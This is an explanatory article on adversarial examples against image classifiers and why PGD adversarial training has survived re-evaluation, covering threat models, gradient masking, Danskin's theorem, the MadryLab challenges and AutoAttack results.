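# Why adversarial training survived scrutiny when most other adversarial defenses did not

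## What does it mean for a defense against adversarial examples to be broken?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker shifts an image's pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that labeled the original correctly gives the altered image a different label. Since 2014 researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses, and most of those that determined attackers examined did not work. The main exception is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against its own current weights. The version with the long record appeared in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It generates training examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack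 that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the model's loss and clips the result back to the allowed size.

Whether a defense works depends on what its paper claimed and what the attacker is allowed to do.

### Attacking a small picture of a frog

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including frogs and ships. Its test set has 10,000 images, each a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In *cifar10 challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited anyone to attack a network of theirs by changing each number by at most 8. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, and each of the other 3,071 values could independently change by as much. A frog still looks like a frog after these changes, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, lists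 a network with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of the unmodified test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

The limit of 8 is the perturbation budget, usually written epsilon. It limits the l-infinity norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031. The other common measure is the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale.

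The l2 and l-infinity budgets each allow changes that the other forbids. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one color value by half its range, about 128 levels, which the l-infinity budget forbids. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, the l2 budget allows only 2.3 levels each, whereas the l-infinity budget allows 8, which produces an l2 length of 1.74. A claim about one norm therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

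The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker may know and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that the threat model also cover the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Following a principle from cryptography, the paper assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system except, perhaps, a small secret that the defender can easily replace. A defense may draw fresh random numbers every time it classifies an image, but it can't rely on its method staying secret. An attack by someone who knows the model's weights and how the defense works is called a white-box attack.

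To break a defense, an attacker must also stay within its threat model. If a paper claims robustness to perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 1.5, a successful attack of another kind may be well worth publishing, but it doesn't break the defense, because the paper made no claim about that kind of attack.

### Why robust accuracy is always an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried, and those last few words cause most of the trouble. What one would like to know is the true worst case. For a classifier $f$, test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a set $S$ of allowed changes, that is

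$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

An image counts toward $R$ only if the classifier gets it right for every allowed change. With 17 options for each of 3,072 values, the number of allowed changes to one image can run to 3,780 digits, so nobody checks them all. Researchers run some collection $A$ of attacks instead, and measure

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in A}\ \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]\ \ \ge\ R.$$

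The inequality holds because the attacks test only a few points of $S$. Adding a better attack can lower $\hat{R}$ toward $R$ but never below it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A finite list of failed attacks doesn't show this, since all of them may share a flaw.

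Only a proof can establish a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack. RobustBench includes a network that provably withstands every allowed change on 32.24% of the test images, while attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true accuracy under attack lies between those figures, a gap of 40 images. This guarantee comes with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network. Carlini and colleagues also note that such proofs cover only the particular images checked.

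An attack can fail even when a network isn't robust. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which means they compute how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss and change the image accordingly. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. Croce and Hein explain one way this can happen. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist as before. But the network's confidence in its chosen class rises to almost 1, the gradient of the usual loss function rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack makes no progress. They found one CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack using the usual loss only reduced its accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%, while much the same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the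 scores reduced it to 41.16%. The network's designers had claimed only 43.17%, so they had not overestimated its robustness by much. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the design of the defense itself.

A defense therefore needs to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed to break that particular defense after it is final and with full knowledge of how it works. Even this test is less reassuring than it sounds when the defenders run it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation by the researchers who proposed them.

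### Broken, eroded, or hardly claimed

A defense is broken when its robust accuracy turns out to be far lower than was claimed, under the same threat model. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then got 30% with their own, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

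The original evaluation already showed that 80% could not be the worst-case accuracy. Adversarial examples made on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access to the defended network should do at least as well as one who uses examples made on another.

A defense has eroded when stronger attacks lower its robust accuracy by a few points but its original claim stays roughly true. The network that Mądry and colleagues released after their contest had 47.04% robust accuracy under their own 20-step PGD attack. Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack, their bundle of four different attacks, and measured 44.04%, three points lower. As of April 2026, RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the lowest known figure for the network.

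Some defenses survive because their claims are modest. Cascade adversarial training, a relative of the PGD method, is one of the two defenses whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. But it claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where a PGD-trained network keeps more than 70%. That figure came from a strong attack in the original paper, which deserves some credit for reporting the bad result. Still, counting both defenses as survivors measures the honesty of their claims more than the strength of the networks. A defense can also survive by claiming robustness only under a narrow threat model. In the extreme case, the attacker doesn't know that a defense exists, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that case.

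### Two rules for counting a break

Tramèr and colleagues count a defense as circumvented when they can reduce its accuracy substantially below what was claimed. They set no numerical threshold and don't require accuracy to reach 0%. This vagueness rarely mattered for the thirteen defenses they studied, most of which fell to the accuracy of a baseline model. One defense, which combined several networks through error-correcting codes, dropped from a claimed accuracy of 57% to under 5%.

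*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models can attack published defenses on their own, uses a different rule. It counts an attack as successful when robust accuracy drops below half of clean accuracy. Carlini, Rando and colleagues propose this count only when a single number is absolutely necessary, and prefer to plot the accuracies of all the defenses. They also warn that a successful attack on their copy of a defense doesn't definitively break the defense, because the copy may be simplified or badly tuned. The rule is attractive because a program can apply it without anyone having to work out what each defense's paper claimed.

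The original PGD-trained network only narrowly passes this test. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, which is 2.15 points above the threshold of 43.65%, half the clean accuracy. The network withstands the attack on 4,580 of the 10,000 images, so an attacker who fooled it on another 216 would have "broken" it. Yet it would have lost less than 5% of its claimed robustness, and the claim would still be nearly true. The network from the contest, whose figures differ slightly, is even closer to the threshold. Its robust accuracy is 44.04% and half its clean accuracy is 43.57%, a margin of fewer than fifty images.

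Croce and Hein's measurements include some defenses that are broken under only the first rule and some that are broken under only the second. All the networks below are for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and all figures are percentages.

| Defense | Clean | Half of clean | Claimed robust | Re-measured | Points lost | Below half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (contest network) | 87.14 | 43.57 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 | No |
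| "Free" adversarial training | 86.11 | 43.06 | 46.19 | 41.47 | 4.72 | Yes |
| Curvature regularization | 83.11 | 41.56 | 41.4 | 38.50 | 2.90 | Yes |
| Replacement for the softmax loss | 80.89 | 40.45 | 55.0 | 43.48 | 11.52 | No |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 45.13 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 | Yes |

The AutoAdvExBench rule counts a defense as broken if its robust accuracy is below half its clean accuracy. Curvature regularization was already broken by this rule in its own paper, which reported 41.4% robust accuracy, yet it lost slightly less accuracy on re-evaluation than the PGD-trained network did. The replacement loss passes, even though its accuracy fell almost four times as much as the PGD-trained network's. The rule also puts free adversarial training (a faster variant of the PGD method) in the same category as adversarial interpolation, although free adversarial training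 lost under 5 points and adversarial interpolation lost 32.

The rule is also easier to satisfy for networks with low clean accuracy. The network with the proof has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy, and it passes by a wide margin.

Comparison with the claim is the better test of whether a defense did what its paper said. The half-of-clean rule measures how much of a network's accuracy survives an attack, which is a reasonable way to score attackers but a poor guide to whether an evaluation was honest or careful. Comparison with the claim has unclear cases too. A drop from 55.0% to 43.48% is hard to call erosion, yet the network is still about as robust as the PGD-trained one.

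### The break prior

Someone who reads about a new defense usually can't attack it immediately, but can still ask how likely it is to be broken. The break prior is this probability before anyone has tried a dedicated attack.

A single break rate is a poor prior for all defenses, because the rate seems to depend on the type of defense. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and got around seven of them, six completely and one in part. All seven relied on obfuscated gradients, while the two whose claims held up both consisted of training on adversarial examples. The pooled rate of 78% is therefore too low for the first group and, judging from only two cases, much too high for the second. The types also overlap, since thermometer encoding in its stronger form included adversarial training and was still broken.

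Many published defenses have perhaps never been seriously attacked, so the lack of a known break is little evidence that they work. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-evaluating old defenses for every ten proposing new ones. AutoAdvExBench found 211 distinct defenses with public code, and reports in a footnote that later analysis showed "over thirty" published defenses to be ineffective. The defenses that have been attacked were often not chosen at random. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and where they expected two defenses to fail in the same way they kept only one. They broke all thirteen, which is striking but isn't an estimate of how often defenses in general fail.

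## How does PGD adversarial training work?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). This attack changes every pixel by epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. They trained a network on an equal mix of clean images and FGSM examples, which lowered its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

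Mądry and colleagues still trained on adversarial examples, but they replaced FGSM's single step with a longer search, PGD, because networks they had trained on FGSM examples had 0.0% accuracy under PGD. They also wrote the goal of training as an explicit optimization problem, so researchers can ask how close a procedure comes to solving it.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each image first:

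$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ and $y$ for an image and its correct label from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ for the loss, and $S$ for the set of allowed changes to the image. The inner maximization attacks the network by searching for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

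Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the attack is therefore white-box and tailored to the final weights.

A low value of this objective would guarantee robustness. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so none of those changes can fool it. But a practical search may miss the worst change, so training may lower the losses that the search finds while the true maximum stays high.

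### The attack and the training loop

In symbols, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by the same step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient $\nabla_x L$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the nearest allowed image. For an l-infinity budget, this means clipping each value separately. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original image, the budget is 8, and the attack has reached 123. If the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take the value to 125, 127, and then 129, which the projection clips to 128.

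(The name is slightly wrong, as Cevher (2023) notes in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a set of lecture slides. The attack climbs the loss, so it's gradient ascent. It becomes descent only if one thinks of it as minimizing the negative loss.)

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the training loop works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels, with the usual random crops and flips.
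2. Add a separate random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value of every image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, using the network's current weights. Move each value by 2 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip it to within 8 of its original value.
4. Repeat step 3 until the attack has taken 7 steps.
5. Treat the attacked images as ordinary training data. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, average it over the batch, and update the weights.
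6. Throw the attacked images away and start again with the next batch.

Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues replaced every clean image with an adversarial one. The attack needs seven gradient computations per batch and the weight update needs one more, so training takes roughly eight times as much compute as usual.

The random start in step 2 makes it hard for the network to lower its training loss without becoming more robust. According to the tutorial chapter, if attacks always start from the original image, training can produce a network whose loss has a misleadingly shallow gradient at that image but is steep nearby. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several random starts per batch, since each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

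Step 6 also matters because adversarial examples made against earlier weights may not fool the current model, so a fixed set of them would soon stop being the worst case.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

Finding the worst change for a linear classifier requires no search. For example, a classifier with three inputs and weights $w=(3,-1,2)$ outputs "frog" if the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is positive and "ship" if it's negative. A frog with inputs $x=(0.2,\,0.1,\,0.2)$ has a weighted sum of $0.6-0.1+0.4=0.9$. This is its margin, the amount by which the sum is on the correct side of zero.

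An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ should lower the inputs with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. Every change then reduces the score:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=0.9-\varepsilon\,(3+1+2)=0.9-6\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the worst input is $(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and the margin falls to 0.3, so the classifier still outputs "frog". At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the worst input is $(0,\,0.3,\,0)$ and the margin is −0.3, so the output changes to "ship". Any $\varepsilon$ above 0.15 is enough to change the output. FGSM finds the worst input in a single step here because each component of the gradient keeps the same sign everywhere.

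Random changes are much less dangerous than deliberate ones. If each of the three inputs moves up or down by 0.2 at random, there are eight possible combinations, and only one of them changes the answer. With thousands of inputs, random changes almost never line up this way, even though the worst case gets worse with every input added. Training on random noise therefore does little to protect against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy images instead of attacked ones, the error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, about the same as with no defense.

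Now train the classifier on this one frog, using the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. A gradient step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, and the multiple is the learning rate times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer. With a learning rate of 1 and no constant term, a step on the clean input and a step on the worst input at $\varepsilon=0.2$ give these results:

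| | Before | After a clean step | After a worst-case step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (3, −1, 2) | (3.058, −0.971, 2.058) | (3, −0.828, 2) |
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 6.087 | 5.828 |
| Margin on the clean input | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| Worst-case margin at 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.291 | −0.248 |

The attack has reduced the first and third inputs to zero, so their weights don't grow. It has also raised the second input, which counts against "frog", so training shrinks that weight. Compared with ordinary training, the clean margin improves a little less and the worst-case margin improves about six times as much.

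Over a whole dataset, the update to a weight $w_i$ is proportional to $y\,x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The first term is the ordinary training update, and the second pulls the weight toward zero. Roughly, a positive weight grows only if $y\,x_i$ is greater than $\varepsilon$ on average. Inputs that are informative but weak lose their influence, because an attacker could reverse them with changes no larger than $\varepsilon$.

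This resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the loss. But in adversarial training the pressure to shrink the weights fades once the classifier is right by a comfortable margin, even in the worst case, whereas an L1 penalty keeps shrinking them. The penalty also overestimates the damage an attack can do to a deep network, because it treats a single change as able to do maximal damage through all the weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues trained successfully on MNIST attacks with an epsilon of 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left their network stuck at over 5% training error.

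Even with a linear classifier, a good attack and a good training step don't by themselves ensure that training settles down. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) modeled adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and a linear classifier take turns making their best response to each other. They proved that the game has a unique, robust stable solution, but that the players may never reach it this way. The loop above changes the weights by only a small step before the attacker responds, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

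### Danskin's theorem, and a mistake in applying it

The worked example took a shortcut. The worst input depends on the weights, but the training step treated it as fixed. PGD training does the same in step 5, and the usual justification is a result from the 1960s called Danskin's theorem. Write the worst-case loss on one image as

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, the theorem gives

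$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

To compute how the worst-case loss responds to the weights, we can find the worst change to the input, $\delta^*$, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient. A small shift in the weights alters the loss at $\delta^*$ and may also move the worst change slightly. The effect of that move on the loss is negligible for small shifts, because $\delta^*$ was already the best the attacker could do. In the linear example the effect is exactly zero, since the worst change stays the same until some weight crosses zero.

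Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it isn't differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on one, which seems reasonable.

The second, larger gap is that the theorem requires the true maximum, but PGD finds a local one. Mądry and colleagues answer that one can apply the theorem to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point. But this only shows that the step reduces the loss against an attacker who stays in that region. The step may increase the loss from a worse change elsewhere in the budget. The tutorial chapter instead gives an empirical rule: the better the inner search, the more closely training behaves as though the theorem held.

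The third problem is an error by Mądry and colleagues, who stated in a corollary that the gradient at any maximizer, unique or not, shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this wrong in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, and Cevher's slides contain a one-line counterexample. In it, the network has a single weight $\theta$, $\delta$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is $\theta\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ all values of $\delta$ are equally bad, so an attack may return $\delta=1$, where the gradient is 1. Training then moves $\theta$ below zero, which increases the worst-case loss however small the step.

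Moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and the faulty proof relies on the inference that moving the opposite way must therefore lower it. That inference holds for a smooth function, but the worst-case loss can have a corner where maximizers tie. At the corner of $|\theta|$, for example, moving in either direction increases the function.

Ties between equally damaging changes to an input can also cause problems away from the minimum. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to another. For example, two changes to a picture of a frog might be equally damaging, with one making the network answer "ship" and the other "deer". A step that lowers the loss on the first may raise the loss on the second by more.

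This apparently matters little in practice. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative that combines several maximizers to find a direction that does reduce the worst-case loss. It gained robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth units and no batch normalization (a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values). On networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, the usual PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory can't explain why. One plausible guess is that random starts lead PGD to different maxima on different passes through the data, so training covers many of them over time.

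Theorists have mostly assumed the difficulty away. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) still assumes that every image has a unique worst change. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) notes that even approximating the outer gradient reliably typically requires a global maximization. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiments.

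### A hundred thousand restarts

The most important of these experiments tested whether PGD finds changes that are nearly as bad as possible. A deep network's loss has many local maxima within the budget. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable and settled for one-step approximations. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

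For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, so a run's starting point made little difference to its result. The losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

The runs found more than one maximum. Their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the allowed box, and the angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the harmful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have led away from them.

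If all the maxima that PGD can reach are about equally high, it doesn't matter much which one the training loop uses. This helps with the inner maximization but makes Danskin's theorem harder to apply, because many maxima are nearly tied.

Ten images is a small sample, though, and even a hundred thousand starts can't rule out a narrow, much higher peak elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such peaks would be hard to find by following gradients.

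Proofs cover much simpler cases. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that the inner PGD attack converges for two-layer networks, but only after changing the loss that the attack maximizes. Their guarantee for training as a whole also assumes that a linear classifier could separate the data.

### Can PGD stand in for every gradient attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the restart experiment that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input won't find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD also withstands all other such "first-order" attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system needs to be secure only against attackers with realistic computing power. They regard this class of attacks as broad enough to be useful because nearly everyone in machine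 learning optimizes with first-order methods.

The conjecture is about cross-entropy loss, and a higher cross-entropy isn't always a better attack. Cevher gives an example with four classes in which the correct answer is "dog". One change to the input leaves the probabilities at 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the network gets it wrong with a loss of 0.71. Another change leaves 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the others. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would choose the second change because its loss is 1.35, nearly twice as high, but the network would still answer "dog".

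Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore give the two sides different goals. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, but the attacker tries to raise the score of some wrong class above that of the correct one. In the CIFAR-10 results on Cevher's slides, the best robustness reached with ten attack steps was almost the same for both methods, at 44.32% for the new method and 44.36% for PGD training, under a self-tuning variant of PGD. The mismatch is real, but it seems to have reduced the robustness of PGD training only slightly.

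Gradient masking is a more serious gap, and one of Mądry and colleagues' own networks had it. They trained an MNIST network against l-infinity changes and then tested it against l2 changes. PGD found few adversarial examples even at an l2 budget of 4.5, and the first version of their paper described this as a sign of considerable resistance. They reversed that reading in a later version, after an attack that uses only the network's decisions showed that the network was much more brittle than PGD had suggested. Some of the l2 changes that PGD failed to exploit were also large enough to change which digit a person would see.

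They traced the probable cause to the network's first layer, which used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it only compared a pixel with a threshold and output zero if the pixel was darker. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so thresholding is an effective way to remove changes of up to 0.3. It also makes the gradient zero wherever a pixel is below the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow there. The filters emerged from adversarial training without anyone designing them. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD fooled it on every test image.

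The l2 result didn't break the defense, which claimed only l-infinity robustness, but it shows that PGD training can itself produce masked gradients.

### Robust networks need more capacity

Even when the search for the worst change succeeds, the network must be able to represent a robust solution. For example, a straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through some of the squares around them that mark the changes an attacker may make. Keeping every square on its correct side can take a far more complicated boundary.

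On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn the digits in ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. Larger networks did learn, and their worst-case loss fell as their size increased.

On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained residual network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The loss on attacked training images fell much further, from 1.11 to 0.0218. This means the standard network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 33% on those images, and the wider one about 98%.

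The wide network had therefore almost solved the min-max problem on its training images, at least as measured by PGD, but it still got more than half of the attacked test images wrong. At this size, the main obstacle had shifted from the optimization that Danskin's theorem is about to generalization, since robustness on the training images didn't carry over well to new ones.

### The original results

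For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. This is large, since changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly gray. The training attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. The CIFAR-10 figures are for the wide network and a budget of 8 out of 255. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
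|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD steps on a different loss, comparing class scores | 94.0 | 46.8 |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 96.0 | 64.2 |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training barely lowered clean accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised robust accuracy by about 42 points.

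The strongest MNIST attack used 100 steps and 20 random restarts per image. Restarts alone lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, and extra steps alone lowered it to 91.8%. Accuracy can drop this much even when the losses are tightly clustered, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the answer for an image close to the decision boundary, and an attacker with 20 tries needs only one success. The strongest CIFAR-10 attack used only 20 steps, and the published results include no restarts for that dataset, so the 45.8% is probably the less reliable of the two figures. The MNIST figure had less room to fall, and the best entry in the contest that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran in *mnist challenge* left a similarly trained network at 88.00%.

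Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The tutorial chapter repeats the MNIST experiment on a smaller scale, with a budget of 0.1. A normally trained network misclassified 71% of the attacked test images, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 2.8%. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the second figure only to 2.9%. The chapter then plots the loss around one test image, along the gradient and along a random direction. The loss rises steeply within the budget for the normally trained network, but is nearly flat in both directions for the adversarially trained one. This suggests that adversarial training made the network less sensitive to small changes, and didn't just make the gradient a poor guide to where the loss rises. The plot covers only two directions in a 784-dimensional space, however, so the loss could still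 rise steeply in others.

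## How well has adversarial training held up since 2017?

Since 2017, public attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 network by about three percentage points and that of the MNIST network by less than two. Most of the well-known later networks trained this way have fallen by similar amounts from the accuracy their papers reported. Meanwhile, new training methods have raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 44% to about 74%. Nearly all of this evidence concerns small l-infinity changes to small images, and the same networks can do very badly against other kinds of change.

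### The MadryLab challenges

In the summer of 2017, Mądry and colleagues opened two contests under their research group's name, MadryLab, inviting attacks on their adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Contestants altered all 10,000 test images and emailed the result. Every pixel value had to stay within 0.3 of the original on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) or within 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The organizers checked that the changes stayed within the limit and reported how many images the network still classified correctly.

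The organizers kept the weights secret for the first few months. Contestants had the training code and the architecture, so they could train similar networks, attack those, and hope that the adversarial examples also fooled the hidden one. The organizers also published a digest of the weights file, a short fingerprint that would let anyone confirm later that they hadn't swapped the network. The best of these attacks reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 92.76%, and came from AdvGAN, which trains one neural network to generate adversarial examples against another. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 63.39%, from one of the organizers' own opening entries, and Mądry and colleagues listed no outside entries for this phase.

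They released the weights in October and December 2017, which turned the contests into white-box tests. Two of the strongest attacks that followed were still forms of PGD. MultiTargeted, from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), runs PGD toward each wrong class in turn instead of only away from the right one. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) changes where PGD starts. Random pixel changes often barely alter a network's outputs, so its attack picks starting points where the outputs differ more.

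| Network | Date | White-box attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52 |
| MNIST | Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62 |
| MNIST | May 2018 | Gradient attack on the gap between class scores | 88.85 |
| MNIST | Jan 2020 | Square Attack (random search) | 88.25 |
| MNIST | Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dec 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04 |
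| CIFAR-10 | Aug 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 44.00 |

The MNIST contest closed in May 2022 with 88.00% still the lowest figure.

More than half of the drop in measured CIFAR-10 accuracy came from running the original attack from ten starting points instead of one. On MNIST, the organizers had already used 50 starting points for their initial accuracy figure of 89.62%, and nearly four years of new attacks lowered it by only 1.62 points. So the main problem with the first CIFAR-10 evaluation was too little computation, and its choice of attack was roughly right.

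Well-tuned plain PGD does almost as well as any attack invented since. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* reports that it reduces the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21%, and *Diversity can be Transferred* reports that it reduces the CIFAR-10 network's to 44.51%. Out of 10,000 images, the best known attacks fool only 21 more on MNIST and 51 more on CIFAR-10. For these two networks, that is good evidence for the conjecture that gradient attacks won't find much more damaging changes than PGD does. But plain PGD takes a lot of computation to get these results. The MNIST figure took 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps for each image. On CIFAR-10, diversified starts reached 44.00% with about a fiftieth of the computation that MultiTargeted used.

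### AutoAttack

Few defenses have a contest dedicated to breaking them. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could test any network without tuning the attacks. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

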